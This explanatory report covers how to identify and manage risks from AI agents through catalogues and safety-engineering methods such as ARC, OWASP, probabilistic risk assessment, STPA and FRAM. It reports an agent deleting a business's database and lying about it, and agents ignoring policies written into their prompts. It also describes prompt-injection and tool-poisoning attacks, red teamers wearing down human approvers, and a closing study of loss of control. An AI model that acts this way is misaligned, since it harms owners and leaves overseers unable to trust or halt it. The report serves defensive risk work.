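# Identifying, measuring and reducing the new, systemic and incremental risks of AI agents

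## What are new, systemic and incremental risks from AI agents?

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools such as web browsers, databases, email and payment services. Most current agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and process documents. Because agents act with little supervision, a mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it. Some of that damage is immediate, like a payment to the wrong account. Some arises from interactions between agents with different owners, and some builds up slowly as people and institutions come to depend on agents.

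Risk management means identifying possible harms, estimating them and reducing them to an acceptable level. Its methods matured in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where the harm to prevent is usually an accident at a specific time and place. An agent wiring money to a fraudster is a similar kind of event. It is much less clear whether the same methods also work for harms that build up from thousands of individually harmless actions.

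### What changes when a model can act

In an invented example, with invented figures, an office gives a simple purchasing agent the job of keeping printer paper in stock, along with access to the stock records, a web browser and a company card. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, it is an agent because it works in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model reads the stock table and plans to compare three suppliers. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the plan into web requests and feeds the resulting pages back to the model. The model picks a supplier, the harness submits the order, and the confirmation page becomes input for the next round. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced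 it, and they don't claim that the mechanism resembles human thought.

A chatbot running the same model could recommend the same supplier, but someone in the office would still have to read the recommendation and place the order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes assistants, which support decisions that a person then carries out, from agents, which take the person's place within some scope and leave people to design that scope and handle the exceptions. With an agent, the office manager would set spending limits instead of buying the paper.

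The model also picks each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task can differ. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent misreads the stock table at the start, the office ends up with the wrong amount of paper even if the price comparison and the payment are flawless.

An agent can also treat text it reads as an instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a scenario in an Indian state revenue department, where three agents handle citizens' grievances. One scanned attachment contains text, invisible to a human reader, that orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the attachment accurately, the second drafts a closure from the summary, and the third has access to the refund tool. The refund could therefore be issued without a bug in any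 component. The purchasing agent faces the same risk whenever it opens a supplier's web page.

Agents of this type already exist. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found products and set prices. It finished the month at a loss after repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it then lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a good deal since, so the sums are a poor guide to today's agents. The way the first loss built up is more instructive, because it came from a run of bad sales, none of which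 would have looked like an accident on its own.

### Hazards, controls and what is left over

Risk managers have a fairly settled vocabulary for such cases. Most of it comes from the international standard ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces. A **hazard** is a source of potential harm. For the purchasing agent, a supplier's page with hidden instructions is a hazard, and so is a company card with no limit. A **failure mode** is a particular way in which a system goes wrong: the agent treats the hidden text as an order from its owner, say, or enters 40 boxes where it needed 4. (This term comes from engineering, and ISO 31073 has no entry for it.)

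**Likelihood** is the chance that something happens, expressed in numbers or in words such as "rare". In risk management the word is interchangeable with "probability", although statisticians use it for a different quantity (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). **Severity** is how bad the harm would be. In safety work, a **risk** is a scenario of harm together with its likelihood and severity. The ISO definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is wider and includes unexpected outcomes that are good as well as bad.

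A **control** is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a spending limit or a colleague who approves orders. **Inherent risk** is the level of risk without controls, and **residual risk** is the level that remains with them in place. Suppose the purchasing agent places 500 orders a year and gets one in fifty wrong, and each mistake costs €200. The inherent risk is ten wrong orders, or €2,000 a year. If the colleague catches eight of the ten, the residual risk is two wrong orders, or €400 a year.

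That calculation assumes the control works, but according to the ISO vocabulary, controls do not always have their intended effect. After a year of uneventful approvals, the colleague may start clicking "yes" without reading and catch only four in ten. The residual risk would then have tripled to €1,200, even though the agent had not changed and nothing had happened that anyone would report as an incident.

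### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The idea of a risk as a scenario with a likelihood and a consequence comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario $s_i$ therefore gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

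$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

A hazard is a source of possible harm, while a risk also includes how likely that harm is. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. The liner is a safeguard, and adding more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, though never zero.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence", which gives an average. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains that multiplying the yearly chance of an event by its damage in euros gives a figure in euros per year. That figure is useful for budgeting, but it treats very different situations as equal, as the invented figures below show.

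| Scenario for the purchasing agent (illustration) | Times per year | Loss each time | Average loss per year | Times per year that a loss is at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the wrong quantity | 10 | €200 | €2,000 | 10.101 |
| Pays a fraudulent supplier | 0.1 | €20,000 | €2,000 | 0.101 |
| Leaks the firm's payment credentials | 0.001 | €2,000,000 | €2,000 | 0.001 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but a firm can absorb wrong quantities indefinitely, while the leak might put it out of business. The last column adds up the frequencies from the worst scenario upwards. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve, and they treated the whole curve, not its average, as the risk. Since nobody knows the true frequencies, they drew a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. They distinguished frequency,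 which is what repeated trials would show, from probability, which is a degree of belief that an analyst can state as a number even where data are scarce.

One objection is that the list of scenarios is never complete. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of. Its probability can be estimated from the fact that nothing in the category has happened in all the years of operation so far, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. This answer works better for reactors than for agents, which have few years of operation and whose underlying models change every few months.

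The three questions apply to gradual harms as well as sudden ones. "Within five years nobody in the office can tell a fair paper price from a bad one" is a valid scenario, with a likelihood and a consequence. In practice, though, an analyst who looks for events will probably not list it, and one who does will have no count of past occurrences from which to estimate its likelihood.

In practice, the list is kept as a **risk register**. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a template for cybersecurity in its December 2025 guidance. Each row describes a scenario and gives its category, likelihood, impact, combined rating, priority, chosen response, response cost, owner and current status. One of NIST's hypothetical entries is the loss of a portable workstation full of digital designs, for example in a taxi. Its likelihood of 0.8 and impact of 0.7 are multiplied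 to give a rating of 56%, and the response is encryption, remote tracking and backups, at a cost of $275,000. A register lets the people who run a system and the people who set budgets work from the same list, and it makes someone accountable for each risk.

NIST describes its template as a snapshot of a single point in time, which is awkward if one register is to cover both gradual and sudden risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also document its assumptions and keep old versions as entries change. Without those versions, readers can't distinguish a rating that has risen gradually over three years from one that was always high.

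### Origin, reach and timing

It is tempting to treat "new", "systemic" and "incremental" as three boxes for sorting risks, but each word answers a different question. "New" is about origin: did the risk exist, in materially the same form, before agents? Overpaying for paper is an old risk. A web page that can set off a payment merely because a machine has read it is a new one. "Systemic" is about reach, meaning harm that spreads widely through connections between systems or through shared dependence on the same one. "Incremental" is about timing. The risk grows through many small changes or harms, none of them alarming by itself. (Writers on existential risk draw a related line between decisive and accumulative catastrophes.)

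A single risk can be new, systemic and incremental. For example, most firms in a country might hand their purchasing to agents that mostly run on the same model, and that model might slightly favour suppliers with tidy online catalogues. Each order could be justified on its own, but over ten years small suppliers could lose business and close, and the firms' own buyers could retire without being replaced. This risk is new because no single model has made buying decisions for so many firms before. It is systemic because the shared model biases the whole market in the same direction, and incremental because the harm builds up one order at a time. A hidden instruction that gets an agent to empty one office's payment card is also a new risk, but it is neither systemic nor incremental.

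Systemic harm can come quickly or slowly. The term "systemic risk" began in finance, where it meant the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply it to any harm that could affect a large part of society. In their hypothetical fast case, a mistake in a decentralised power grid run by AI causes a widespread blackout and brings ordinary life to a halt. Their slow case is social media polarisation, which they say is already under way as news outlets, ranking algorithms and public opinion interact to drive people further apart over years. However, ranking algorithms are not agents in the present sense, and researchers dispute how much of the polarisation they cause. Such disputes are typical of slow harms, because polarisation has no clear starting point from which investigators can trace the cause,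 as they can with a blackout.

### The EU's "systemic risk", and marginal risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense. *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it.

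The legal definition therefore includes spread, but it starts from the model. If ten thousand purchasing agents on a cheap, middling model all placed the same mistaken order on the same morning, the result could be systemic in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the legal one. The rules apply to agents indirectly. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on a model that presents systemic risk, the Act places additional obligations on the model's provider, which is a different party from the office that connected the model to a company card.

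Incremental risk, which describes growth over time, is also distinct from the related idea of **marginal risk**, the difference in risk between a system and a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk. European transport regulation contains a similar idea, under which a new system must not carry more risk than the existing state of the art. The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is a problem because AI developers choose different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's.

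Small marginal risks can add up to a large incremental one. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which baselines keep shifting and the absolute level of risk rises unnoticed. Suppose each release of the purchasing agent causes 5% more loss than the one before it, and the developer tests each release only against its predecessor. Each test shows a difference small enough to accept, but after ten such releases the yearly loss is 63% higher than at the start.

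## Which risks do agents add, and how are they catalogued?

Before giving an agent a payment card, a company needs a list of what could go wrong. If its staff write the list from memory, they will mostly remember risks that have been in the news. A catalogue provides a ready-made list, and some catalogues include a procedure for selecting the risks that apply to a particular system.

GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a detailed procedure of this kind called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the framework, which is designed for organisations where a central team oversees many agents and can't study each one from scratch.

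### From a description to a list

An ARC assessment begins by describing the agent under three headings. **Components** are the parts of a single agent, namely the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. **Design** covers the connections between agents, each agent's permissions, and the monitoring that lets people trace what happened. **Capabilities** are the actions the system can carry out on its own. Khoo and colleagues list 13, including planning, delegating to other agents, searching the web, making payments, running code and changing files.

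GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is organised around capabilities instead of a checklist of tools, because many products let an agent search the web with much the same risks, whereas a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent do many different things. Rules for each tool would also go out of date quickly. The framework separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability. The office purchasing agent from the previous section would have at least four capabilities: planning, internet access, business transactions, and file and data management.

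The assessor next considers how each element could fail. ARC has three broad failure modes. In *agent failure*, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal. In *external manipulation*, someone tricks the agent. In *tool or resource malfunction*, something the agent relies on breaks, is compromised by an attacker or is inadequate for the task. The assessor then names the resulting harm, using nine categories such as data breaches, service disruption, illegal activity and misinformation. Khoo and colleagues call these harms "hazards", whereas in the ISO vocabulary a hazard is the source of a harm.

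Every entry in the register combines an element, a failure mode and a harm. If a supplier's web page contains hidden instructions, for example, the element is the agent's internet-access capability, the failure mode is external manipulation, and the harm could be almost any of the nine listed. The 20 elements (four components, three design elements and 13 capabilities), three failure modes and nine harms give 540 possible combinations. Many of them make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support.

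The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. Impact depends heavily on the setting. For example, an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work. Likelihood depends more on the failure itself, such as how easily an attacker could repeat it and how much access the attack requires. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, treats risks that reach both minimums as "relevant" and needing controls, and excludes the rest.

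Requiring a minimum score for both impact and likelihood can exclude risks that are rare but disastrous. The credentials leak in the previous section's illustration would probably score 5 out of 5 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, and so be left off the list.

Each risk in the register comes with suggested controls at three levels. Teams must adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls as written. They may adapt Level 1 ("standard") controls, and Level 2 ("best practice") controls are meant for high-risk systems. For the risk of an unreliable model, for example, logging all its inputs and outputs is Level 0, human approval of high-impact actions is Level 1, and reading the developer's safety documentation is Level 2.

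### Two hypothetical agents

Khoo and colleagues apply the procedure to two invented systems. "Researcher" takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. "Vibe Coder" lets people without technical training describe a simple web app, then writes the code, runs it and puts the app in a test environment.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
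| Minimum impact score | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

Hidden instructions on web pages are one of the ten risks relevant to Researcher. This risk scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could do harm well beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have succeeded in several real cases and don't need access to the system. The ten risks lead to 17 controls.

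Vibe Coder has more relevant risks partly because it can do more, and partly because its hypothetical owner is more cautious and set a lower minimum for likelihood. One of the 25 is the deletion of database tables, which scores 3 for impact because the app never leaves the test environment, and 4 for likelihood because a Replit coding agent had already wiped a business's database. Khoo and colleagues also describe such failures as "relatively rare", so another assessor might well have given a 2 for likelihood.

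The examples don't show how much of the increase from 10 to 25 comes from the lower threshold. The threshold's effect seems to vary between agents. In an appendix with 28 scored entries for Researcher, none of the excluded entries would become relevant if the minimum likelihood fell from 4 to 3.

The totals are inconsistent. That appendix lists nine relevant risks, not ten, and only three of their identification numbers match those in the main text. The printed register has 46 entries, fewer than the 48 said to apply to Vibe Coder. Most likely the text and the appendices use different versions of the register. The examples demonstrate the filter, but they are not evidence of how risky such agents are, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

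### What developers worry about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. All of them had already dealt with risks in an agent product.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three most concerning of eight principles, such as privacy or reliability. They then rated how relevant the associated risks in the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's own catalogue, were to their product. In the hour-long interview they recalled recent team discussions about risk and ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and controls on both sides. Lee and colleagues identified ten risks in what the developers said:

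| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) | Fully covered in IBM's Atlas? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate model output | 19 | Yes |
| Actions nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Yes |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 | Yes |
| Attacks on tools and other resources | 10 | Yes |
| Violation of the agent's policies | 8 | No |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 | Yes |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Yes |
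| Compounding errors | 7 | No |
| Compounding latency (delay) | 4 | No |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | Yes |

Developers usually write an agent's policies into its prompt as instructions. The agent can ignore them, so, as one developer put it, the constraints "are not really constraints". Chaining models, tools and agents together can also compound errors and delays. A catalogue that treats each part separately can easily miss these risks, because each part may work acceptably by itself.

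The developers often made their products less agentic to reduce the risks. Fifteen limited the agent's adaptability, in one case by having it follow a fixed workflow instead of choosing its own steps. Eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, seven had people approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. These limits also made the products less useful, and 12 developers described a trade-off between safety measures and performance. Some teams added a second model to check the first, but 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also used language models.

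Job losses and user privacy, two of the public's main concerns about AI, were not central for these developers, although many worried about data leaks. The Atlas has entries on jobs, people's ability to think and act independently, and over-reliance on agents, so it covers several slow harms that these developers gave little attention. The developers prioritized risks that threatened performance, sales or legal compliance, and harms that spread over years and across many companies rarely threaten these.

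The sample came from one company and included only people with experience of the problem, so awareness elsewhere may well be lower. The counts show how many developers mentioned each risk, so a risk that three people raised could still be more common or more damaging than one that 19 raised.

### Attacks, failure modes and tests

Other catalogues divide the subject differently. OWASP (2025), a software-security community known for its top-ten lists, released one for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, who co-leads the project, goes through the ten:

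- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply-chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust
- rogue agents

Most of these describe an attacker's actions. A cascading failure can also start with an error, as when one security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack and other agents shut down the network in response.

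Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failure modes by whether they affect safety or security, and by whether they are novel or already existed. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven more after a year of red teaming, in which Microsoft staff attacked agents to find weaknesses. Two of them, supply-chain compromise and goal hijacking, closely match OWASP entries. More specific additions include the "visual attack" and "session context contamination". In the first, an image or screen element contains instructions that a person would not notice. In the second, an attacker plants information early in a long task, and it biases later steps without any single step setting off an alarm.

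The auditing firm Eticas designed its catalogue, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), so that each entry fits one test procedure. It splits a risk that needs two methods and merges two risks that auditors would always test together. The catalogue has 70 entries in ten categories, one of which is agentic AI.

They also separate a risk from the mechanisms behind it. A model can leak personal data because somebody entered it earlier in the conversation, or because the model memorised it in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published benchmark results to grade an early version of GPT-4 on the first mechanism. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. They based the grade on the worst result, because an average would have hidden how easily the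 model could be led to leak data, and gave it an E, the lowest grade. The model is long out of date, but the example shows how a catalogued risk can be measured.

| Catalogue | What one entry is | Coverage | Slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues (ARC) | An element, a failure mode and a harm | Safety and security of an organisation's agents | None on dependence, lost skills or jobs |
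| OWASP | A security risk | The ten most critical for agents | Excessive trust, where an attacker exploits it |
| Microsoft | A way in which an agent fails | Safety and security | Contamination that builds up within a session |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues (Eticas) | A harm that one procedure can test | All kinds of AI | Bias that grows over time; over-reliance and loss of human control |

Two companies with identical incidents could report different main problems if their risk lists use different units. For example, Khoo and colleagues cite the Replit case as evidence for the risk of deleted data, which they attribute to the file-management capability. Sotiropoulos puts the same case under rogue agents, because the agent invented its own maintenance task and then, according to Replit's chief executive, lied about what it had done.

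### New risks, or old ones amplified?

Security specialists tend to present agent risks as new. Sotiropoulos writes that agentic AI "brings novel risks", and a board co-chair of the OWASP project speaks of "a different class of threats". In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) refers more cautiously to "potential new risks", such as unauthorised or erroneous actions by an agent that can make payments or update a database.

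Lee and colleagues, however, note that researchers generally treat agent risks as extensions of the risks of generative AI. The IBM developers often saw them that way too. In their view, errors were not new, but layers of models and tools made them more frequent and more serious. Microsoft's taxonomy includes both new and existing risks. Its 2025 version, for example, classed the impersonation of agents as novel and the poisoning of an agent's memory as an existing problem that agents make worse.

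Part of the disagreement is about what agents are compared with. Unauthorised payments are a new risk compared with chatbots, but employees with company cards have long posed the same risk. A more useful question is whether existing controls still work.

Microsoft has good reason to call supply-chain attacks on agents a novel risk. Software companies routinely check outside components for malicious code, but an agent also reads descriptions of its tools. An attacker who changes a few sentences in a description can redirect the agent without altering any program, so a scan for malicious code would find nothing.

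A compromised agent can claim permissions it doesn't have, and another agent may act on the claim. This risk is less clearly new, because programmers have long known the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with high privileges is tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them. With agents the deception happens in ordinary language, but the traditional remedy of verifying identity still applies, and Microsoft recommends it.

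Whether a risk is new or existing is a poor guide to its priority. Microsoft's red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that didn't individually seem to need review. They also often succeeded with poisoned memory and with instructions hidden in outside content. Microsoft had classed all three as existing problems that agents amplify, so a company that worked only on the "novel" risks would have left its weakest points unaddressed. Red teaming shows what skilled testers can achieve, but it provides little evidence of how often real attackers try.

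### Should a catalogue leave out unproven risks?

ARC advises keeping only risks supported by research or actual cases. This stops a register from filling with speculation, and because laboratory research counts as evidence, a risk can be included before anyone is harmed.

Microsoft's experience offers a rough test of ARC's rule. Microsoft based its 2025 taxonomy largely on interviews, early operational experience and threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed). Over the following year, red teaming confirmed some predictions, disproved others and found failures that nobody had predicted. ARC's rule would have helped to keep out the false predictions, but it would also have delayed any correct ones that didn't yet have research or cases behind them. Microsoft's announcement gives no count of each, so we can't tell from it whether the rule would have kept out more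 false predictions than it delayed correct ones.

Evidence of a risk can also emerge between a company's reviews of its register. According to Microsoft, poisoning tool descriptions went from a theoretical risk to a real attack in 2025. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a similar change in OWASP's yearly report on agent security, which listed plausible threats in its 2025 edition and documented vulnerabilities and breaches in its 2026 edition. A company that applied ARC's rule strictly and reviewed its register once a year could have been exposed for months to an attack it had considered and struck off.

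Missing evidence can keep a risk off the list, and it can also lower the score of a risk that is listed. Khoo and colleagues give Researcher a likelihood of 2 for reproducing copyrighted text, partly because nobody had demonstrated this for web search agents. They also give a 2 to failures that nobody can audit afterwards, which they consider possible in theory but not yet demonstrated for research agents. Yet they give controversial content a 4, despite the lack of systematic academic evidence, because it is easy to produce. That score rests on an understanding of how the system works, which also seems a good reason to list a risk.

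The evidence rule works least well for gradual harms. Case studies usually start from an incident, and there may never be one in an office whose buyers slowly lose the ability to judge a price. Research could eventually document the loss, but only after it had happened. None of the 46 risks in ARC's printed register concerns lost skills, growing dependence or jobs. This may be partly because the framework's stated scope is safety and security, but the evidence rule would also make such risks hard to add.

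Galdon Clavell and colleagues label each of their 70 entries "established" or "emerging". They class 38 as emerging, including the whole category that covers over-reliance and loss of human control. Agentic AI also started as an emerging category, and they promoted it after pilot tests and comparisons with other frameworks. Eticas keeps its emerging entries internal, so outsiders can't use them directly, but any company could keep unproven risks in its own register, mark them as unproven, and write down what evidence would lead it to promote or delete each one. This rule is better than ARC's for gradual harms, and it requires little more than a few extra rows. It only helps with risks that somebody has already thought of, and finding the others takes methods that start from the system instead of a list.

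## How can hazards be found that no catalogue lists?

The office with the purchasing agent could check every catalogue in the previous section and still miss a hazard that comes from its own arrangements, such as the agent being able to change an order after a colleague has approved it. To find such hazards, someone has to study what this agent can do, who can stop it and how people work with it day to day. Researchers have recently tried three methods from safety engineering on AI: probabilistic risk assessment, System-Theoretic Process Analysis and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method.

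### From a system's features to a harm

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates. The classical version assumes that they can identify most failure modes in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that this assumption fits language models poorly when they work in open-ended settings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore adds a structured search for scenarios, which assessors carry out before they estimate anything.

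The search covers four kinds of "aspect". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as cybersecurity. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the areas where harm occurs, including people's privacy, public infrastructure and ecosystems. The ARC framework also starts from capabilities but matches them to a ready-made register, whereas here the assessors write their own scenarios.

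Assessors take each aspect of the system in turn, imagine it at the highest plausible level while holding everything else fixed, and work out what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. A purchasing agent could order 40 boxes instead of 4, or it could succeed at something nobody wanted, such as negotiating a ruinous discount from a small supplier. Assessors can also examine aspects in pairs. Web access and a payment card are each fairly low-risk alone, but together they let a stranger's web page trigger a payment.

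Assessors then trace the pathway between the system and the harm in both directions. First, they work forwards from a feature to its consequences. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an agent that can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker slips in a document containing instructions, and the agent later retrieves it during a routine query and forwards confidential data. Assessors also work backwards from the harm, listing what must have happened first. If the office starts from "we paid a criminal", it may notice a route that involves no attack on the agent, such as a false invoice from a supplier's hacked email account.

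The likelihood of a scenario comes from multiplying the chances of its steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". To illustrate with invented figures, the purchasing agent can certainly make payments, so the first term is 1. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone tries to exploit this within a year, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attempt gets past the colleague. The scenario then has a likelihood of 1 in 200. But if attackers strike at the end of the month, when the colleague is busy and misses half of all attempts, the likelihood rises to 1 in 40. The last term must therefore reflect how the colleague performs during attacks, which may be much worse than on an average day.

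Because nobody has good data on most of these steps, assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact figures. There are nine likelihood levels. The highest runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, the next from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on. Severity has six levels:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
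| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The printed scales contain some apparent mistakes. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 equate one death with $10 million, so the damage at level 4 should probably be $400 billion. In the unemployment row, level 5 starts at 15,000 people, far fewer than the 12 million at level 4. The likelihood scale also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

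A lookup table turns each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table keeps rare disasters near the top, whereas ARC's minimum scores can exclude them. A global catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 in 100 million gets a 6, while a plane crash with a likelihood above 1 in 10 gets a 5. This order is defensible because, at the bottom of each band, the expected number of deaths is five for the catastrophe and two for the crash.

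The scales are meant for harm to society, and even the worst purchasing scenario in the earlier illustration, a loss of €2 million, would fall below level 1. An office could still trace pathways in the same way but would need its own severity scale.

Wisakanto and colleagues make some provision for gradual harm by listing "propagation operators", which describe how a harm changes as it spreads. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system is biased against a group of patients. The small harms add up with use ("accrual"), other healthcare providers adopt similar models ("correlation"), and medical practice adapts to the systems ("entrainment"), until the whole group is at a disadvantage. However, the summary of an assessment gives the highest risk level found as the overall level, so thirty separate scenarios at level 3 would still produce an overall 3. A second table shows how many scenarios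 there were.

### Four ways for an approval to go wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. In the first, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses in bad circumstances. For the office, the losses might be wasted money and interrupted work, and one hazard would be a binding order for something nobody needs.

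Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The colleague controls the agent by approving or rejecting its orders, and the agent controls the basket on the supplier's website. The colleague sees only the approval screen, not the basket.

The third step is to check each control action for four types of error. The table applies them to the colleague's approval.

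| Type of unsafe control action | Example (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The colleague leaves a correct order waiting, and the office runs out of paper |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The colleague approves 40 boxes when the office needs 4 |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The colleague approves a draft, and the agent then switches to a dearer supplier |
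| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | A standing approval for one supplier stays in force after its bank details change |

Most people designing an approval step would think of the 40 boxes, but the switched supplier and the outdated standing approval are easier to overlook. Cancelling an order's approval whenever the order changes could address the first, and making standing approvals expire could address the second. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to manage with AI, because it can act much faster than the people controlling it.

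In the last step, analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might not help. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal way to do this, intended to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers spot gaps. It divides the explanations into four classes. In the ordering example, the colleague may see the correct number, 40, and approve it anyway after a year of faultless orders. The screen may wrongly show 4 because it displays the agent's summary, which contains that error. The colleague may reject the order, but the rejection may never reach the website. Or the rejection may reach the website, but the supplier ships the paper anyway. These explanations need different remedies, since a more accurate screen would not help a colleague who has stopped reading it.

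### When nothing has failed

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced, starts from the work that people and machines do. Analysts list the activities, or "functions", and describe each by up to six aspects (unrelated to those of Wisakanto and colleagues): input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) uses code review to explain how analysts then find couplings between functions by matching names. If the output of one function also appears under a different aspect of a second function, variation in the first can affect the second.

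The analysts then consider what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its normal range. In an invented case, the office's stock clerk updates the records every Friday instead of every day. The agent rounds orders up to a full pallet to get a discount. At the end of the month, the colleague approves orders after only a glance at the stock records. None of these habits is a failure, but if a delivery arrives on a Thursday at the end of the month, the records still show a shortage, so the agent orders another pallet and the colleague sees no reason to object.

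### Three analyses of one coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and FRAM to the same case in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026). They also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that looks for gaps in documents describing how an organisation intends to run a system.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that writes and runs code for a generic AI company's own systems. They based their description of the company on legislation and public documents, mainly those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that the company already had monitoring, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review of code. They asked how people might still become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

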